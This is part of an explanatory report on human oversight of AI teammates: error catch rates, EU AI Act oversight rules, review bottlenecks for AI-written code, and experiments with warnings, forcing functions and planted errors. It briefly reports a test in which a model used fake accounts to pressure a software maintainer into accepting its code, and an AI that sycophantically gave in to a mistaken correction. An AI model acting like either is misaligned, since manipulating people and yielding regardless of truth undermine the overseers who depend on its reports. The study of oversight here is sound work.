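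Disagreeing with Lisa in private also carried little social risk, but people challenged it less there than in front of their partner. In private they could leave the conversation, so they had less reason to argue.

In the Claude conversations, blunt users often didn't criticise the AI's work. Shao and colleagues classified each conversation by the main thing the user did with the AI's output. Criticising it and asking for specific changes was most common in tasks with moderate stakes, such as internal documents, where it was the main response in only 18% of conversations. Outright rejection was the main response in 1–2% of conversations, whatever the stakes. Far more often, users reworked the output to fit their own needs. These categories may miss some challenges, since a user who mostly reworked a draft might also have corrected a mistake in it.

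Users criticised and reworked the output less in the highest-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, than in the tier below. The share of conversations in which they mainly asked for explanations or more detail rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. But asking for an explanation can itself be a challenge, and the figures don't distinguish users who doubt a contract clause from those who don't understand it.

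Pushing back usually seemed to help. Among conversations that hit a difficulty, 81.5% ended productively when the user challenged the AI's reasoning, and 76.8% did when the user corrected a factual error. But people tend to object when they already know something is wrong, so these figures don't show that users in general would benefit from objecting more. The study also can't show how many errors users missed.

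When objecting is socially easier, people will object on less doubt (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms) without getting any better at telling right from wrong. A manager who feels free to contradict ALEX-3 should catch more of the errors they half suspect, but will also dispute more correct figures. The talkative participant who shrugged off the virtual co-host's accurate complaint made this kind of mistaken objection.

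A colleague might correct a mistaken challenge, but an AI may just give in, so its agreement is poor evidence that the challenger was right. Shao and colleagues reprint a chat from a public collection in which a user who is getting help with a browser extension asks whether the settings file needs a name field. The AI apologises for leaving it out, although it had just listed the name among the file's contents.

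### Could agreeable AI make colleagues harder to contradict?

People who get used to AIs that rarely disagree might come to want colleagues to be just as agreeable, and then take ordinary disagreement as an insult. One of the 22 Microsoft employees interviewed for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) predicted this, but the researchers didn't measure whether it is happening.

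If it did happen, people might challenge AIs more than they challenge colleagues without having become any more careful with AIs. In the formula, *s* would fall for colleagues and stay the same for AIs.

Other people in the study still wanted candour from their colleagues. One interviewee said a great co-worker doesn't agree when agreeing would mislead, and a survey respondent thought frank conversations were fine even if they caused some discomfort. But Choudhuri and colleagues asked what people value in a co-worker, and people who value frankness in a survey may not enjoy it in a meeting.

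## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight stops an error only if the person in the loop notices it, is willing to object, and has the power to stop it. The previous section's formula for the catch rate, *n* × *s*, covers noticing and objecting. If *p* is the share of objections that succeed, then

share of errors stopped = *n* × *s* × *p*.

A manager who notices half the errors, objects to 80% of those and gets their way 90% of the time stops 36% of all errors. If the same manager notices only 30% of the errors, they can stop at most 30%, even if they object to every error they notice and always get their way.

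Giving an AI a place in the team seems to mostly affect whether people notice errors. At firms that list AI on their organisation charts, managers who read about ALEX-3 found fewer errors, even though they had nobody to confront and were free to flag anything. Managers at other firms showed no such drop, so the problem may be limited to some workplaces.

People could be more or less willing to object to an AI teammate than to a human one. They are blunter with machines, but they may hold back if the colleague who chose the AI is in the room. An AI can also pressure people itself. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) has described a test in which a model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its code.

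Giving an AI a job title doesn't by itself change a manager's power to stop it. If ALEX-3 reports to a manager who has to sign the budget, the manager can still refuse. The manager loses some of that power if the firm gives the AI a vote or lets it pay an invoice before anyone has approved it. Even a manager with full authority to reject a budget has little power if they have only five minutes to read it.

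### How many errors get through?

The share of work that still contains an error after checking is

errors that get through = *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *e* is the error rate and *c* is the catch rate. Suppose a colleague makes an error in 6% of documents and the checker catches 60% of them, while an AI makes an error in 4% and the checker catches 30%. (These numbers are invented, and each faulty document has one error.)

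| Per 1,000 documents | Human colleague | AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 60 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 36 | 12 |
| Errors that get through | 24 (2.4%) | 28 (2.8%) |

The AI makes a third fewer errors, but more of them get through. To break even with the colleague, its error rate has to satisfy

*e* × (1 − 0.30) = 0.024,

which gives *e* = 0.024 / 0.70, or about 3.4%. The AI therefore has to make about 43% fewer errors than the colleague just to make up for the weaker checking. Alternatively, the checker could catch 40% of the AI's errors instead of 30%.

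The gap in catch rates is much larger here than in the experiments. At firms that list AI on the org chart, managers caught 37% of the errors when the software was labeled a tool and 30% when it was labeled an employee, ALEX-3, so they missed 63% and 70%. If those rates held at work and nobody did a second review, calling the software an employee would let about 11% more errors through.

Weak checking also makes an AI look better than it is. In the invented example, the firm would record 36 errors by the colleague and 12 by the AI. The AI would appear to make a third as many errors as the colleague, when it actually makes two thirds as many. A manager who relied on those records might decide to check the AI even less, which would reduce its recorded errors further.

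### When is less checking the right choice?

Checking takes time, and it makes sense to spend less of it on a source that is usually right. A check is worth doing if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *L* is the loss from a missed error and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs €5 of a manager's time and catches 60% of errors. With an AI that errs 4% of the time, each check has a 2.4% chance of preventing an error, so it pays for itself if a missed error costs more than about €208. For a colleague who errs 6% of the time, the threshold is about €139. If a typical error costs €170, a sensible manager will check the colleague's work and leave the AI's alone.

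An AI can even be accurate enough to need no checking. In the example, an AI that made errors in less than 2.4% of documents would leave errors in fewer documents without checking than the colleague does with checking. People who challenge an AI less than they challenge a colleague may therefore be using their time well.

This argument depends on the AI's true error rate, which the firm's records may understate. It also assumes every error costs the same. Suppose 27 of the AI's 28 uncaught errors cost €100 each, and the other is a €50,000 payment to the wrong supplier. The AI's errors would then cost €52,700, compared with €2,400 for the colleague's 24 errors at €100 each. Halving the number of small errors would barely change the comparison.

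A school that looks only at the average error can also miss which students bear it. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, the algorithm label added an average of only about 0.04 points, across harsh and lenient marks, to the error left after teachers' corrections. But students whose first mark was too harsh would have lost another 0.20 points.

Errors may also repeat across departments. If Alex misunderstands how to budget for conferences, one department's budget is wrong, but if ALEX-3 makes the same mistake while drafting every department's budget, they may all be wrong in the same way. A manager who compares two of them will see conferences treated the same way in both and may assume this is company policy. Once somebody finds the error, though, the firm can often correct it everywhere at once.

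### What does the law require?

The main legal rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess students. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (usually the developer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

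- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list concerns noticing errors and having the power to stop them, and none of it directly addresses whether a person will be willing to object. A separate article comes closer by requiring the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

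Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum catch rate. The provider has to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the system didn't announce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness, and they criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can warn about overreliance, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and whether to introduce the system to staff as a tool or as a colleague.

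The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in security footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks matter because two-person cockpit crews missed as much as people working alone. However, this requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

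None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and education. The EU then amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which it published on 24 July and which took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in some products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

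Even then, Article 14 won't cover most AI teammates. The Greek teachers' grading algorithm would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. An AI that drafts a travel budget or writes code for an online shop generally wouldn't. A firm can give such a system a name and a place on the org chart without any duty under Article 14 to ensure that somebody can oversee it.

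Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. A firm can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

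### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though much of the evidence suggests they can't. The promise of a human check gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems that they might otherwise have had to fix or reject. It also lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who approved the decision.

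In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man in a shop's security footage. The match report included a warning that it wasn't grounds for an arrest. A security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody even though there were several people in the loop.

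Working conditions make such failures more likely. Green has pointed out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is overseeing it.

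One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch the errors that matter. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate with help from software that scores each family's risk. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, though nobody had told them which were which. The staff could compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records. A manager who sees only ALEX-3's finished budget has less to check it against.

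Another reply to Green is that a weak check is better than none. In the invented example, a checker who catches only 30% of the AI's errors still cuts them from 4% to 2.8%. But this reply works only if the firm would have used the AI anyway. If it adopted the AI because somebody would be checking it, the right comparison is with the human colleague, whose errors got through 2.4% of the time. In that case, the checker helped to justify a system that lets more errors through.

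Green's proposal keeps human oversight, but an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval before it adopts the system. This is a demanding standard for a firm that wants help with its budgets, but the firm could easily borrow the evidence requirement by planting known errors in a few of ALEX-3's drafts and counting how many its managers find.

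### How much depends on human checking now?

AI companies rely on humans to check the code behind their own products, including new AI models. AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that AI had not significantly sped up its research from end to end. Both findings come from the assessment of AI research risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

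Like the GitHub records, the 88% figure measures how often people are involved, not what share of errors they catch. A developer who tells an agent what to build has steered the change, even if they barely read the result. In the other 12% or so, somebody may still have reviewed the finished code.

Reviewers also have more to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team whose bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

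If reviewers can't keep up, uncaught errors can grow much faster than output. Suppose 4% of an AI's changes contain an error, and a team has time to review 1,000 changes properly, catching 60% of the errors in them. If the AI makes 1,000 changes, 16 errors get through. If it makes 8,000, the other 7,000 go unreviewed and add 280 errors, for a total of 296. Output has grown eightfold and uncaught errors more than eighteenfold, with no change in the AI's accuracy or the reviewers' care. Automated tests and AI reviewers would catch some of these errors, and the team could save its human reviewers for the riskiest changes.

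Uncaught errors could matter more as AI helps to build its successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that such self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's release of four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. He also said that humans would keep oversight of the process, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Outsiders have little data to judge whether that oversight is keeping pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track this, because existing data come mainly from tests of what AI models can do.

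## What gets people to question an AI teammate more?

Researchers haven't yet found a measure that reliably makes people catch more of an AI's errors. Warnings have worked in some experiments and failed in others, as have exercises that make people think before accepting an answer. People stay alert when they know that an AI is poor, but a firm would have to accept a worse AI to get that effect. Some measures that a firm could adopt immediately, such as naming a person who is responsible for each AI agent, are still only proposals.

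A measure can also produce more objections without making anyone better at spotting errors. The invented checker in the first section caught 60% of errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct proposals. Suppose a stern memo makes this person object on less evidence, and they now dispute 20% of correct proposals. If their ability to tell right from wrong (*d*′) stays at 1.53, they will catch about 76% of errors. In 100 proposals with 10 errors, they will catch one or two more errors and make nine more false challenges. This could be worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm.

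### Warnings

A warning is the easiest measure to take, and the best tests of it build on an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Students played doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which appeared ten times. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a second experiment, people kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off.

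*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) added warnings to this task. In the first of three experiments, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, some people read only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares people who read a warning with people who did not.

| | AI's errors caught, with warning | AI's errors caught, no warning | AI's mistake repeated once it was off, with warning | AI's mistake repeated once it was off, no warning |
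|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 87% | 71% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 | 83% | 70% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 | 68% | 65% | 15% | 24% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings raised the catch rate with almost no increase in false challenges. With or without a warning, people rejected fewer than 2% of the AI's correct recommendations. False challenges were probably rare because the cells were on the screen, so a doubtful participant only had to look at them. By contrast, a manager who doubts ALEX-3's travel line has to find out which conferences the team attended.

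The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who had no AI classified 96% of the same samples correctly, and even the warned group made about eight times as many mistakes. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off, because the warned group then no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But this is weak evidence, because the direct comparison between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) wasn't significant either.

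They also recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong caught 87% of the errors, while a third group, who read that 80% were correct, caught 80%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The standard disclaimer under a chatbot's answers may have no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the disclaimer and 15.3% without it. They rarely followed the advice even without the disclaimer, so it could not have reduced that rate by much. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the experiment measured how much students resisted the AI, not whether they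 caught its errors.

Even lengthy training can leave people vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

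### An AI that people know is flawed

People check an AI's work more when they know it is often wrong. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022. He had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. Some had an AI they knew was about 85% accurate, others had one they knew was about 75% accurate, and the rest had a nearly perfect AI or none. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each résumé and made better decisions than those with the 85% AI.

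To make up for a worse AI, people have to catch many more errors. Suppose, to simplify, that the recruiters' only mistakes were AI errors that they let through. The better AI makes 15 errors per 100 résumés and the worse one makes 25. If recruiters catch 30% of the better AI's errors, 10.5 get through. With the worse AI, they have to catch more than 58% to let fewer through.

Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend buying bad AI, and the extra time per résumé would cancel much of the benefit of having it. His experiment also ended after 44 résumés, so it can't show whether recruiters would have stayed alert for a year.

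A more practical idea is for a good AI to show when it is unsure. According to the research review in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. This helps only if the AI tends to express doubt about the answers it gets wrong. Suppose a budget has 100 lines and ten mistakes, and ALEX-3 marks 20 lines as uncertain. If those 20 lines contain seven of the mistakes, a manager can find all seven by checking only a fifth of the budget. If ALEX-3 marks lines at random, the manager can expect to find only two and may wrongly trust the rest.

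### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer first, so that they have something to compare with the AI's. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes someone stop and think before continuing. For example, a manager might have to write down roughly what travel should cost before opening ALEX-3's draft.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis of a patient before giving their own. They studied 70 doctors using a version of GPT-4, now an old model. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own first. Both groups then saw a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

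Answering before seeing the AI's analysis didn't improve the doctors' final answers. Those who answered first scored 82%, against 85% for those who saw the analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. Those who answered first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding the six who didn't follow the instructions.

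Despite this result, deciding first may still help people catch errors. The AI alone scored close to 90%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary reference sources, so deferring to it usually helped. Everett and colleagues also didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't measure how many each group would have caught.

When doctors in the trial answered first, the AI could read their answers before giving its own, supposedly independent, analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion. The obvious remedy is to have the AI write its answer without seeing the person's, and to keep the AI's answer hidden until the person has finished.

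*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes something similar for accountants, who would record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's view. The paper calls it an open question whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a wrong first estimate, and so challenge the AI more often when it is right.

### Questions that interrupt the reader

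Other forcing functions come after the AI's answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five writing plans by GPT-4o, each with a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

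People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and also rejected the fewest sound plans, as you would expect if their judgment had improved. But the only group they significantly outperformed was the one that answered the "what if" questions, which missed the most errors. Their rates of missed errors and false rejections were both lower than the control group's, but not significantly. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that these questions work better than asking none.

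Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a firm that relied on its staff's preference could pick the worse of the two. In earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, people similarly disliked the forcing functions that most reduced overreliance.

Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and presumably need the interruption most.

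Making answers easier to check might work better than making people think harder. In five experiments with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link from each charge to its receipt would help the manager much more than an explanation of how conference budgets work, because two charges with the same receipt are easy to spot.

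### An AI that argues back

A firm could also assign a second AI to object. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues gave groups a devil's advocate, run on a language model, that argued against either another AI's recommendation or the group's majority. They found some evidence that groups relied on the other AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against its recommendation. That is more promising than adding a dissenter to a panel, which made people reject good advice along with bad in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

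People may also ignore an AI that raises objections. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, for example when choosing a team leader.

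Every group held two 20-minute text discussions, one with an AI and one without. In half the groups, the AI questioned the emerging consensus after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this, so they couldn't tell when an objection came from the junior.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI objected | AI objected and relayed the junior's views |
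|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the AI raised its own objections, and one said it made them feel less conspicuous. Lee and colleagues designed the secret channel to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe. Seniors often dismissed the AI's messages ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and a junior whose idea was in the message had to watch. With only 12 juniors in each AI condition, the size of these effects is uncertain.

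The juniors also worried about who was really speaking. One complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal. Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Their opinions also arrived late because they had to wait for the AI's next turn.

Juniors typed somewhat more when they had the private channel, though they didn't send more messages. Across the experiment, groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so this figure doesn't measure how often groups caught mistakes, but it shows that a group can contain more dissent and still make the decision it would have made anyway. Lee and colleagues suggest making everyone reply to the AI's objection before a vote, but they haven't tested this.

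The experiment also concerned objections to people. If a firm used one agent to challenge ALEX-3's budget, the manager might find that agent just as easy to ignore, and an agent built on the same model might miss the same duplicate charge. Holding the argument where colleagues can hear it would probably help, since people questioned Lisa more in front of others than in private.

### Making somebody answerable

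If people check an AI employee less because its mistakes seem like someone else's responsibility, a firm could name one person responsible for each agent's output. None of the experiments here tested that rule in a workplace, but several tested whether people check more carefully when told they are responsible.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 physicians in China ten cases and advice from GPT-5.2. The physicians diagnosed each case before seeing the advice. Those who read that they were fully responsible for the outcome got 60% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59% for a control group that read nothing about responsibility. Those who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 50%, though that drop could be due to chance.

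A fourth group, which got reminders about responsibility when its diagnosis differed from the AI's, did best, with 72%. Liu and Wu think the timing mattered. But the other two groups that read about responsibility also saw a prompt before they finalised an answer, so the wording could explain the difference. The physicians in the best group also agreed with the AI and changed their own diagnoses more often than the control group did. They may have done better by accepting good advice, without catching any more of the AI's mistakes.

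A reminder that appears only when the person and the AI disagree can't help if both make the same mistake or if the person hasn't formed an opinion yet. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the reminder, and ten cases are too few to tell whether they would.

Older studies disagree on whether accountability helps. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but that may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Naming a responsible person may therefore help some people, but people named in a policy document won't necessarily feel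 responsible.

A firm also has to stop people from passing the checking upwards. Two managers who each catch 37% of a budget's errors would together catch about 60% if both checked it independently. If the first just forwards it to the second, they still catch only 37%, even though the file shows two reviews. A firm could require people to list what they checked and found before they request a second review, and show the second reviewer that list only after they have made their own. This is also a proposal, and it would take up time on every budget, including the correct ones.

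### Planting errors

A firm that plants known errors in ALEX-3's drafts to see how many get caught can also find out whether any of these measures works. Airport security already does something like this, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that used the same method. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. The most experienced rated 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3%. Their scores of about 80% with correct suggestions did not show how rarely they would catch an error.

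The main difficulty for a firm is numbers. If its managers catch a share *c* of *m* planted errors, the margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *m*).

With 10 planted errors and a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about ±30 percentage points, which makes the result nearly useless. With 100 planted errors, it is about ±10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Wiles and colleagues found (37% versus 30%), a firm would need about 700 planted errors under each label. A large company could collect that many in a year, but a single department couldn't.

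The firm would also have to count how often reviewers dispute correct lines. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, because catching obvious typos would make the reviewers seem better at finding errors than they are. Somebody has to remove any planted errors the reviewers miss before the firm acts on the budget.

Planting errors might make people check more, because errors would no longer be so rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. But Wolfe's later experiments suggest that people miss fewer targets when they are common mainly because they become more willing to say they see one. If so, managers who expect planted errors would catch more of ALEX-3's real errors, but would also dispute more of its correct figures.
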